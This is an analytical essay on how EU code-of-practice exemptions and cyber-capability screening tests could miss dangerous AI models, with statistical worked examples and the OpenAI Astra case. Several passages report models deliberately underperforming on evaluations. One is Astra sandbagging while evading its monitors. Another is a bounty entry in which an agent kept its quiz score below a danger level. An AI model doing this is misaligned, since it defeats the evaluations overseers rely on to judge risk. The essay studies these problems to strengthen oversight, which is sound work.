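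The choice between the two readings affects how low the chance of danger must be to justify an exemption. Suppose a dangerous model would do $500 million of damage, the developer's own tests catch 80% of such models, outside evaluators would catch half of the rest, and the developer acts on half of the dangerous models caught. Skipping only the outside tests then costs an average of $500 million × 0.10 × 0.5 = $25 million per dangerous model. If those tests cost $50,000, skipping them makes sense when the chance of danger is below 0.2%. Skipping the developer's own full tests as well would save $100,000 in total but raise the average loss to $225 million, so the chance of danger would have to be below about 0.04%.

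### Guidance and use in 2026

The AI Office could settle which reading is right. The chapter's chairs asked it to keep issuing guidance, and asked the Commission to review the text regularly, perhaps every two years, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. In September 2026 the Commission was still offering the original version. A task force of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, first met in January to coordinate on guidance and other matters (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a long interpretation of another part of the chapter. Appendix 2 doesn't seem to have an equivalent yet.

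At least one signatory, OpenAI, has written the exemption into its policy. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "similarly safe or safer" status as a reason not to update a model's report at the six-month mark. The framework leaves out the Code's requirement that the model qualify on every identified risk, and it doesn't name any model that has been exempted. Outsiders may never learn of one, because developers don't have to publish a summary for a qualifying model.

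Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents and run its own evaluations. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

### Showing that a model is not stronger

The score condition resembles a non-inferiority test in medicine. A drug company that wants to show that a cheaper drug is not meaningfully worse than the standard one decides in advance how much worse would be tolerable. It succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is within that limit. The PROPER trial of the lung-clot checklist worked this way. Under the Code, the developer has to show that the new model is not meaningfully stronger than the reference model.

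An ordinary significance test isn't enough, because a small test can fail to find a difference that exists. For two models that each answer about 65% of *n* questions correctly, with unrelated errors, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is:

1.645 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ *n*)

Only a gap in one direction is worrying, so the 95% margin is one-sided and uses a multiplier of 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96. The margin is 2.5 points on the full 1,987 questions of WMDP-Cyber and 7.8 points on 200 questions. If the new model were really five points stronger than the reference, it would fail to score significantly higher more than 70% of the time on 200 questions, but only about 5% of the time on the full set.

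Under a non-inferiority test, this uncertainty counts against the developer. Suppose the reference model scored 65% and the evaluator will tolerate an increase of less than three points.

| | 1,987 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error on the gap | 2.5 points | 7.8 points |
| Score the new model must stay below | 65.5% | about 60% |
| Chance that an equally knowledgeable model passes | 63% | 15% |

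With the short test, a model that knows exactly as much as the reference would usually fail, and the developer would have to use more questions or arrange the outside tests.

The Code's phrase "within a negligible margin of error" can support this approach or undermine it, depending on how it is read. It could mean that the error must be small enough to ignore, which would rule out a 200-question test, or that any score within the margin of error counts as equal. On the second reading, a new model scoring 72% on 200 questions would match a reference model scoring 65%, and a developer could make the exemption easier to get by using a test with a larger margin of error. The duty to leave a wide safety margin for measurement error favours the stricter first reading, as do the Code's rules for evaluations, which list large samples and statistical power as signs of a sound result.

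Applying "lower than or equal" literally to the raw scores would be too strict. A model that is as knowledgeable as the reference model has about an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. With five benchmarks and independent errors, it would score no higher than the reference model on any of them only about one time in 32. That may be why developers can disregard minor increases.

### Comparing answers question by question

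The developer can narrow the margin without writing more questions. Two related models usually get many of the same questions right and many of the same ones wrong, and these don't affect the gap between their scores. Only the questions that exactly one model answers correctly do. If the two scores are close and *d* is the share of such questions, the margin is about:

1.645 × √(*d* ÷ *n*)

| Questions that only one model gets right | Margin on 1,987 questions | Margin on 200 questions |
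|---|---|---|
| 45.5% (unrelated errors) | 2.5 points | 7.8 points |
| 30% | 2.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 15% | 1.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 5% | 0.8 points | 2.6 points |

If two models disagree in this way on 15% of the full set, an equally knowledgeable model's chance of passing the three-point test rises from 63% to about 96%, but with 200 questions it rises only from 15% to 29%.

Comparing the models question by question can also reveal changes that don't show up in the total score. Suppose a new model answers 30 more of WMDP-Cyber's 272 exploitation questions correctly than the reference model did, and 30 fewer of the 271 background questions. Its total is the same, but its exploitation score is 11 percentage points higher.

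The developer needs both models' answers to the same questions, with the same prompts and settings. This is easy if it made both models, but much harder if another company made one of them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare across developers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and cyber evaluations vary at least as much.

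### What comparison gains

Comparing a model with a reference model only requires knowing that the reference is acceptable, not which score corresponds to danger. It also largely cancels errors that affect both models, such as mistakes in the answer key.

A fault that affects only the new model has the opposite effect. For example, if the new model refuses more questions than the reference did, it will look weaker than it is. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by applying the Code's general rules for evaluations to the benchmarks. Developers must therefore use techniques that bring out a model's full ability and reduce the risk that it underperforms on purpose.

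The clause probably works best when a developer releases several models of different sizes at once. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of releasing Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, together. Once the developer has shown that Opus is safe and has given the other two similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them. The smaller models would normally score well below Opus, so the developer wouldn't need careful statistics to show the difference. Their similar training also makes it less likely that one of them is unusually good at hacking.

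Evaluators' limited time is also a reason to concentrate on the largest models. The chairs drafted the chapter for about five to 15 developers and cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. Developers can already go without outside evaluators if they search early and find no qualified ones. Testing every small variant would leave the available evaluators less time for new frontier models.

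### Equal scores, unequal skill

The score condition is reliable only if the benchmarks are. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest knowledge score but solved the most Cybench challenges, so a developer could have used a knowledge test to exempt it by comparison with any of the other three models. The Code would probably prevent that particular mistake, because the models came from different companies and had very different designs, and a developer would struggle to argue that it knew of no relevant differences.

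Comparisons between models from the same company are more likely to pass the score condition. Alias Robotics' alias1 scored much higher than alias0 on Cybench, but at most slightly higher on each knowledge test. Both models are far too small for the Code to cover, but they show how a model that is better at hacking could still meet the score condition if the only benchmarks were question sets.

The exemption would then depend on whether the company could have foreseen the improvement. The company described alias1 as the version with better reasoning, which would lead a cautious developer to expect more skill at hacking. Training on hacking transcripts would be an even clearer warning. Training on general use of software tools is a harder case, because a developer might honestly expect it to improve only coding. The scenario condition helps if the developer notices that the model can now work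 unaided for much longer, which makes new kinds of attack possible. But both conditions depend on what the developer knows or foresees, and outside evaluators are useful partly because they find things the developer didn't expect.

The Code doesn't say which benchmarks are light-weight, so a developer could include a small hands-on test. METR's sample framework suggests Cybench and CVE-Bench for hacking, but no question sets. Cybench measures hacking ability more directly than a question set does, but it has only 40 challenges. If two models each solve about 30% of them in one attempt per challenge, the one-sided margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 17 percentage points, assuming the results are independent. Using both question sets and hands-on tests would help, since the Code requires the new model to score no higher than the reference model on every benchmark.

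That requirement is weaker if the developer decides which benchmarks are relevant after seeing the scores. A new model that is truly three points stronger than the reference model would still score no higher on a 500-question benchmark about 16% of the time. If results were independent, a developer with five such benchmarks would have about a 57% chance of finding at least one that showed no increase, but only about a one in 10,000 chance of finding no increase on all five.

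In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects to this sort of discretion because developers partly set their own criteria for compliance and don't have to disclose choices such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation. The objection is weaker for Appendix 2 than for some other parts of the Code, because a developer must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office and keep records of its key decisions. But the public may see none of this. Fixing a list of benchmarks before testing would answer much of the criticism without requiring an absolute cut-off.

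Even an honestly chosen benchmark can become saturated, and a new model will then match the reference model's score regardless of what it can do in practice. The Code requires benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art", which should exclude saturated ones if the AI Office enforces the requirement.

### Drift through successive references

If a developer clears model B by comparing it with model A, then clears model C by comparing it with B, small increases in capability can add up. If each model is allowed to score up to two points higher than the last, the score can rise from 65% to 75% in five steps. Statisticians who work on drug trials call the same problem "biocreep", in which a series of drugs, each slightly worse than the last, can end with one that barely works.

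Under the invented bell curves used earlier to place a cut-off, each two-point rise in score multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by *e*^(2 × 20 ÷ 64), or about 1.9. Five such rises multiply the odds by about 23. If the first reference model had a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the fifth successor would have a chance of about 2.2%. Five successors needn't take long, since xAI released at least four successors to Grok 4 in about 13 months.

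The Code is unclear about whether it allows such a chain. A newer model can become a reference only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A developer could argue that B meets this condition because it went through every step the Code required for it. But Appendix 2 also describes a qualifying model as having skipped parts of that process, which suggests that B can't become a reference until the developer completes them. The stricter reading would prevent this kind of drift, since every exempt model would have to match one that had been through the whole assessment.

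The other two conditions don't clearly solve the problem. A developer could truthfully say at every step that it knew of no material difference from the previous model. The Code requires a developer to reassess its whole framework at least once a year, which might reveal the accumulated change. A more reliable fix would be to compare each new model with both the original reference and the latest one, and to apply the same limit to both gaps. In the example, the developer would then have had to stop after the first two-point rise and arrange a full assessment.

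### When the reference itself is dangerous

If the reference model is dangerous and nobody has noticed, the developer will clear another dangerous model even if the comparison is accurate. Suppose a reference has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a developer uses it to clear ten models that are exactly as capable. On average, 0.2 of the ten will be dangerous, the same as if each had passed a separate assessment with a 2% error rate. But the shared reference creates a 2% chance that all ten are dangerous, while separate assessments would almost never be wrong about all ten.

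Reference models from before July 2025 are the weakest in principle, because the Code doesn't require any assessment of them. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the European market when the chapter came out. All three predate the cutoff. They are now well behind the leading models, and more than a year of public use gives some evidence of how much harm they cause. But a low rate of known harm may partly reflect the safeguards around a model, and an open-weight model with the same scores would lack that protection. The known-differences condition covers safeguards and how people can use a model, so it should exclude such a model.

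A serious incident or a better test could show that a reference model was less safe than it seemed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. If a reference model lost its status, the six-month period would apply to every model that depended on it. The developer would still have to act on a known danger during those months, because the Code separately requires it to restrict, withdraw or fix a model whose risks are unacceptable. But if the developer was only unsure about the dependent models' risks, it could keep them on sale without outside testing for up to six months. For models with downloadable weights, even an immediate retest could come too late. A developer could limit the damage by recording which reference model each exemption relies on, and by retesting the most capable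 dependent models first.

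## OpenAI's Astra: when a dangerous level could not be ruled out

A developer can also finish its first round of tests without knowing whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company's safety policy already split testing into a frequent automated tier and a rarer, more expensive one.

### Two tiers of testing

The first tier of testing in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "scalable evaluations", automated tests that stand in for a dangerous ability. OpenAI wanted tests it could repeat often because advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training than before. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The second tier uses "deep dives" to check whether the automated results are right.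 For example, experts might try to misuse the model, or outside evaluators might run a long study.

Every model the framework covers takes the automated tests before release. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then reads the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a danger level, or ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores are below their thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, which in effect exempts the model from the second tier. OpenAI says it wants tests with high recall (sensitivity), but the framework gives no error rates.

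The automated cyber tests include hands-on hacking as well as questions. One test is a set of capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI's best score on it rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*. Another, ExploitBench, has the model develop attacks on known software flaws. A low result on tests like these is better evidence of safety than a low score on WMDP-Cyber, so OpenAI's policy is not a precedent for exempting a model from hands-on tests because of its answers to multiple-choice questions.

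OpenAI also treats any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. To get closer to the model's full ability, it tests a version that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best agent software available. A lower bound can show that a model has reached a level, but to conclude that it hasn't, the evaluator has to add an allowance for ability the test didn't bring out. The framework doesn't say how large this allowance should be.

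The framework has looser rules for models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one it has already judged to be below its "High" level. They ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe their abilities have risen significantly. The CTF-Dojo results suggest that training on a few hundred hacking transcripts might be enough to cause such a rise, and OpenAI might not notice it without a hands-on test.

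In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but it doesn't seem to have published a new version. Its assessment of Astra used the same danger levels and mix of automated and expert tests.

### From "cannot rule out" to "reached"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two cyber levels. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the lower level, which includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

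The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that has reached Critical until it has specified suitable safeguards. While it was unclear whether Astra had reached that level, OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused only the internal work that didn't meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring Astra whenever it was used as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns.

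OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the material in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

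The verdict still required judgement. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described expert-led attacks on two. In Irregular's outside tests, Astra averaged a 59% success rate on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attacks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the elite challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test.

### Three verdicts instead of two

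A cut-off sorts models into two groups, but OpenAI needed a third verdict for 25 days. An evaluator can define all three by estimating a range for the model's true ability:

- Ruled out: even the top of the range is below the danger level.
- Undecided: the danger level lies inside the range.
- Reached: even the bottom of the range is at or above the danger level.

Suppose the danger level starts at 50% on a hands-on test. The evaluator thinks a model's true ability could be up to 5 points below its score, because of luck, or up to 20 points above it, because better agent software might improve its performance. A model that scores 25% is below the danger level, since its true ability is at most 45%. A model that scores 60% has reached the danger level, since its true ability is at least 55%. If a model scores 40%, its true ability could be anywhere from 35% to 60%, so the evaluator can't rule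 out the danger level, although a simple 50% cutoff would have cleared the model.

Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds in medicine create a similar middle group, the patients whom the doctor should test.

The third verdict is easily misreported as a definite finding. On 18 August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. In its own post that day, OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached that level.

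Deliberate underperformance makes it harder to rule out danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors noticing. This happened when testers pushed the model to evade the monitors. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. The framework's remedy is a testing method that overcomes the problem or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. If that estimate is above the danger level, a low score does not settle whether the model is dangerous.

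### What it costs to treat "undecided" as dangerous

In the invented bell curves used earlier, harmless models average 60% and dangerous ones 80%. Suppose the evaluator rules out danger for any model scoring below 66.8%, which misses 5% of dangerous models, and declares any model scoring above 78.6% dangerous, which wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Assume also that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous.

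| | Ruled out | Undecided | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models, on average | 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Harmless models, on average | 72.2 | 16.9 | 0.9 |

If the evaluator treats undecided models as safe, 4.3 of the 10 dangerous models are released without further checks. Treating undecided models as dangerous reduces that to 0.5, but also holds back about 17 harmless models until a deep dive clears them. If each delay costs $2 million a week and a deep dive takes four weeks, holding back all the undecided models costs about $166 million. That is roughly $44 million for each dangerous model caught, assuming the deep dive catches them all. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model costs $500 million, as in the earlier example, but not if it costs $5 million.

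The choice also affects the developer's incentive to improve a weak test. A vague test leaves many models undecided. If "undecided" counts as safe, the developer can release them all and has little reason to improve the test. If it counts as dangerous, every week of doubt costs the developer money, so a better test pays for itself sooner. But the developer then also has a reason to stretch the meaning of "ruled out", so it is important to settle the definition beforehand.

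For most models, a low score on a knowledge question set probably doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous, because nobody has shown how many dangerous models such a screen misses. Exempting a model from hands-on hacking tests because of that score means treating it as safe without knowing whether it is.

OpenAI's delays and extra computing are hard to attribute to the Astra verdict because the company was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in. It paused some training for two weeks after that incident and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the suspicion about Astra led it to extend monitoring beyond training and tests to every use of the model with tools. Monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. A significant number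 of jobs also stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

The caution proved right, because OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Under the opposite rule, OpenAI could have kept training and using the model under its ordinary controls for those 25 days. This one case doesn't show how many harmless models the same rule would delay.

### How quickly the tests aged

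OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking in February 2026, and by August it could not rule out that another had reached Critical. By then, a cut-off calibrated in February would have been based on a different generation of models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an even sharper change on its own test. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built its earlier networks with a weak path for models to find, but planted none in this one.

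| Model | Runs in which it compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary user could do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and the GPT-6 Astra figure leaves out runs that didn't finish. Neither point is enough to explain the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

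No model had completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI found that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

Zero Energy would have been a poor reference standard before Astra. An evaluator who defined danger as compromising that network, and tested GPT-5.6 Sol and weaker models, would probably have had no dangerous models in the sample, so the screen's sensitivity would have been undefined. One generation later, both Astra models met the definition in every completed run. The evaluator would have had no partial successes to predict this from, and any cut-off would have required extrapolating beyond the calibrated range, which is also a weakness of PACE.

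The Astra models are unlikely to be exempted from hands-on tests, since leading models score so high on knowledge questions. A cut-off score matters more for the models that follow them. In July 2026 AISI found that open-weight models trailed leading models by less on its cyber tests than in 2025, when the gap was six to ten months. It cautioned that this didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do keep pace, models that now seem safely behind could reach Astra's level within a year, perhaps through agentic training that barely raises their knowledge scores.

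### What remains of Cybench

Mythos probably completed the whole Cybench set in about April 2026, roughly two years after researchers published the challenges. AISI was reporting on the model's Preview version at the time.

A fully solved test can still serve as a reference standard for a low danger level. For example, an evaluator can use Cybench to check whether small models can solve 30% of its tasks. But Cybench can't separate High from Critical, so validating a screen on it shows only that the screen detects the level of skill Cybench requires.

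Old challenges also leak into training data. A model that remembers published solutions may pass without the skill to attack a new target, so the reference standard would label a harmless model dangerous. OpenAI addressed this risk on ExploitBench by building a set of newer flaws. But replacing the reference standard changes which models count as dangerous, so the screen's sensitivity, measured against the old standard, no longer applies. Before using the screen again, the evaluator has to run the new test on the calibration models, including those that scored below the cut-off.

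### Setting an expiry date

An evaluator could calculate an expiry date from the safety margin and the pace of progress. AISI measures that pace by the length of the cyber tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too.

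If the longest task that exempted models can complete would have to grow by some factor before they became dangerous, the margin lasts for:

months until expiry = doubling time × log₂(factor)

With a factor of four, the margin lasts 16 months at the November rate but 9.4 months at the February rate. At the February rate, an evaluator who needs three months to collect scores and publish a cut-off would have about six months to use it. Both rates come from doubling times for leading models. Ideally, the margin would be based on how fast hacking skill rises among models with the same knowledge score, but until someone measures that, the fastest recent estimate is the safer choice.

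An expiry date alone would not have protected against the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in a single generation. The cut-off should also lapse when developers adopt a new way of training agents, when much better agent software appears, or when a model solves the whole reference test. It should lapse at once if an exempted model turns out to be dangerous. METR's template already combines a six-month limit with a trigger based on computing power, but neither would catch a training change that used little computing power and came the week after an evaluation.

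The date should come earlier for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them after a bad result on a later test. The cut-off has to be reliable on the day of release and leave enough margin for any agents people later build with the model.

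## What a validation study would have to show

An expiry date is useful only if the cut-off worked in the first place. To show that it did, an evaluator has to give many models both the question set and the agentic test, regardless of their scores on the questions. Kline and colleagues did the equivalent for the lung-clot checklist with 8,138 patients, and Meta ran both tests on four models.

### What to fix before testing begins

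Before running any tests, the evaluator should write down the danger level, the reference standard, the cut-off and the acceptable miss rate. An evaluator who chooses any of these after seeing the scores can make a poor screen look good.

A study would have to define the danger level as something a tester can count. OpenAI defines its Critical level partly by attacks on "many" hardened systems, and a study would need to replace "many" with a number. A simulated network makes this easier. For example, a study could count a model as dangerous if it completes all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in at least one of ten attempts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI, reports that it did so exactly once. If the rule required two successes, Kimi K3 would not count as dangerous, and a screen that exempted it would be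 scored as correct.

The reference standard needs a fixed token budget, because a model that runs out of tokens fails regardless of its ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast the leading models seem to improve. The budget needed depends on the model generation. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit beyond a million tokens per attempt for two unnamed models on Cybench and InterCode-CTF. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network used 73.1 million tokens. A study that stopped every model at five million tokens would probably have recorded Astra as harmless.

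The number of attempts at each task also matters. In the joint exercise, one model solved 49% of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so for 57%. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the average success rate stopped shrinking after about five attempts. Five attempts are therefore enough to estimate the average but too few to catch rare successes reliably. If a model succeeds one time in ten, an evaluator has only a 41% chance of seeing a success in five attempts and would need 29 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

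Some of those attempts are avoidable. AISI's published tool, optstop, stops repeating a test once the estimated score is precise or stable enough. It cut planned runs by 57% to 97% on public benchmarks such as MATH. AISI warns that stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, and the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. If a validation study counts a model as dangerous after a single success, the evaluator loses nothing by stopping there and can use the remaining attempts on models that keep failing.

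The target also has to stay the same for every model. On Zero Energy the goal was to recover the stored password hash of one administrator account, so it is clear whether a model succeeded. But Zorz notes that the setup error was a faulty router setting, and that AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. If AISI corrects the setting or restores the feature, the network becomes a different test. A study that used both versions would treat two different danger levels as the same.

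The evaluator should choose the cut-off on one group of models and check it on another, as the PERC researchers did with patients. The acceptable miss rate depends on the costs, which in the earlier example required a sensitivity of 99.9%. The plan should also say how to count refusals, crashes and unfinished runs, since each can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### How many dangerous models the study needs

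Testing harmless models shows how much money a screen would save, but only dangerous ones show how many it would miss. If a screen's true sensitivity is *s*, it will flag all of *n* independent dangerous models with probability *s*ⁿ. The evaluator can rule out any value of *s* that makes a perfect result less than 5% likely. The number of dangerous models needed is therefore:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(*s*)

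| Sensitivity to show, with 95% confidence | Dangerous models needed, no misses | Dangerous models needed, one miss | Models to test if one in ten is dangerous, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 590 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 2,990 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 30,000 |

At $50,000 per agentic test, the smallest of these studies would cost $29.5 million, and an evaluator would recover that only after 590 exemptions. The largest would cost about $1.5 billion.

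These numbers assume that the screen misses none of the dangerous models in the study. A screen with a true sensitivity of 99% would flag all 59 only 55% of the time, so an evaluator who tested exactly 59 would have about a 45% chance of failing to show a sensitivity of at least 95%.

There are far too few models to validate the screen well. By December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. If 30 of them had been dangerous and the screen had flagged every one, that would show a sensitivity of at least 90%. But far fewer models have reached any level of capability worth worrying about. When CAISI reported on Kimi K3, that model and four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones". Flagging all five would show a sensitivity of at least 55%. AISI had seen two models succeed at Zero Energy by December 2026, and flagging both would show a sensitivity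 of at least 22%.

PERC's researchers judged their rule by a different figure, the share of exempted patients who had a clot. If an evaluator did the same, the study would need fewer dangerous models, or none. If 149 exempted models took the agentic test and all turned out harmless, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of exempted models are dangerous. But 2% is far too high for the costs assumed earlier. Showing with the same confidence that the share is below one in 10,000 would require testing about 30,000 exempted models and finding them all harmless.

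An evaluator could create more positives by training many small models on hacking transcripts, as CTF-Dojo did, and giving them the question set before and after training. This would have to be done at a modest danger level and in a secure environment. The trained models would probably be the most informative cases in the study, but several versions of the same base model, such as Qwen3, would not count as independent models.

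### Models from one family

Related models tend to share the causes of a miss, such as refusals or trouble with a prompt format, so each additional related model adds less evidence than an unrelated one would.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If a study has *n* dangerous models in families of *m*, and the correlation between misses within a family is *ρ*, then:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

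Here is what happens to a study with 60 dangerous models, in ten families of six, when the screen misses none.

| Correlation within a family | Effective number of models | Sensitivity shown, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 84% |
| 1 | 10 | 74% |

If a study has no misses, every model has the same result, so there is no way to estimate the correlation within families. The cautious choice is then to count each family once. Both models that have solved Zero Energy are versions of Astra, so they count as one positive, and flagging it shows only that the screen's sensitivity is above 5%.

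Even models from different companies may be related if one company trains on another's outputs. The evaluator should at least keep each family in one group when dividing models into those used to set the cut-off and those used to check it. Otherwise the check will partly measure how well the screen works on relatives of the models used to set the cut-off.

### When nobody tests the exempted models

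Suppose an evaluator screens 100 models, gives the agentic test only to the 60 that score above the cut-off, and finds that 12 of them are dangerous. The screen's sensitivity looks like 100%, because all 12 known dangerous models scored above the cut-off. It would look like that however bad the screen was, because nobody gave the other 40 models the agentic test. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

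Testing a random sample of the exempted models can correct the bias from leaving them untested. Suppose the evaluator tests ten of the 40 exempted models and finds one dangerous. At that rate, about four of the 40 would be dangerous. Adding the 12 that the screen caught gives about 16 dangerous models in all, so the screen's estimated sensitivity is 75%. The estimated negative likelihood ratio rises from zero to 0.58, which means a low score would reduce the odds of danger by only about 42%.

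That estimate is very rough, because finding one dangerous model in a sample of ten is consistent, at 95% confidence, with anywhere from one to 16 dangerous models among the 40. The screen's sensitivity on these 100 models could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 92%.

An audit that finds no dangerous models provides only limited reassurance. In the next table, the screen has again caught 12 dangerous models, and the audit finds none among the 40 exempted models.

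| Exempted models audited | Most that could have been missed, at 95% confidence | Lowest sensitivity on these 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 57% |
| 20 | 4 | 75% |
| 30 | 2 | 86% |
| 40 | 0 | 100% |

Even the last row covers only these 100 models. Catching all twelve dangerous models shows only that the screen would catch at least 78% of similar ones in future.

The evaluator can learn more from the same number of tests by auditing some groups more heavily, provided that every exempted model has a known chance of selection. For example, it might test all ten models just below the cut-off and six chosen at random from the 30 further down. A dangerous model found in the first group would count as one miss, and one found in the second would count as five, because only one in five of those models was tested. Testing only the models that look suspicious would probably find more dangerous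 ones, but it would give no estimate of how many remain among the rest.

Auditing ten models at the earlier price uses $500,000 of the $2 million that the 40 exemptions save. It makes sense to keep auditing after the study ends, because audits would show the evaluator when newer models no longer fit the cut-off. The evaluator or a regulator, not the developer, should draw the sample of models to audit.

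### A best-effort score

A low score is good evidence only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. For a question set, that means keeping the best result from several formats, as with WMDP-Cyber. It also means using a version of the model that doesn't refuse and training it briefly on similar questions. Both the study and anyone who later uses the cut-off have to treat every model this way. If the cut-off is based on best-effort scores and a developer submits an ordinary score, a capable model could fall below it because the developer made less effort.

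*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a model may score below its ability. The testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). For demanding cases, the paper recommends repeated rounds of new prompts, tools and further training until the gains become small. Training on successful examples may also expose sandbagging, though it can fail if the examples don't suit the model.

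Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to deceive testers like this. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize-winning entry in which an agent deliberately kept its score on a security quiz below the stated danger level. The case shows that a model can do this, but not how often one would do it unprompted, because contestants could refine their entries until they produced bad behaviour. OpenAI reported a similar ability in Astra a year later.

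Evaluators should therefore keep the cut-off and the purpose of the test out of any file the model can read. That may not be enough, since a model could guess the purpose from the questions. A low score also saves the developer money and time under an exemption rule, while nothing depends on the score in a research project. A validation study could therefore overestimate the test's sensitivity under the rule, even if the models and questions stay the same. Having outsiders run the question set would remove much of the developer's opportunity to influence the result, but the model could still influence it as much as before.

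### Why models just over the line are easiest to miss

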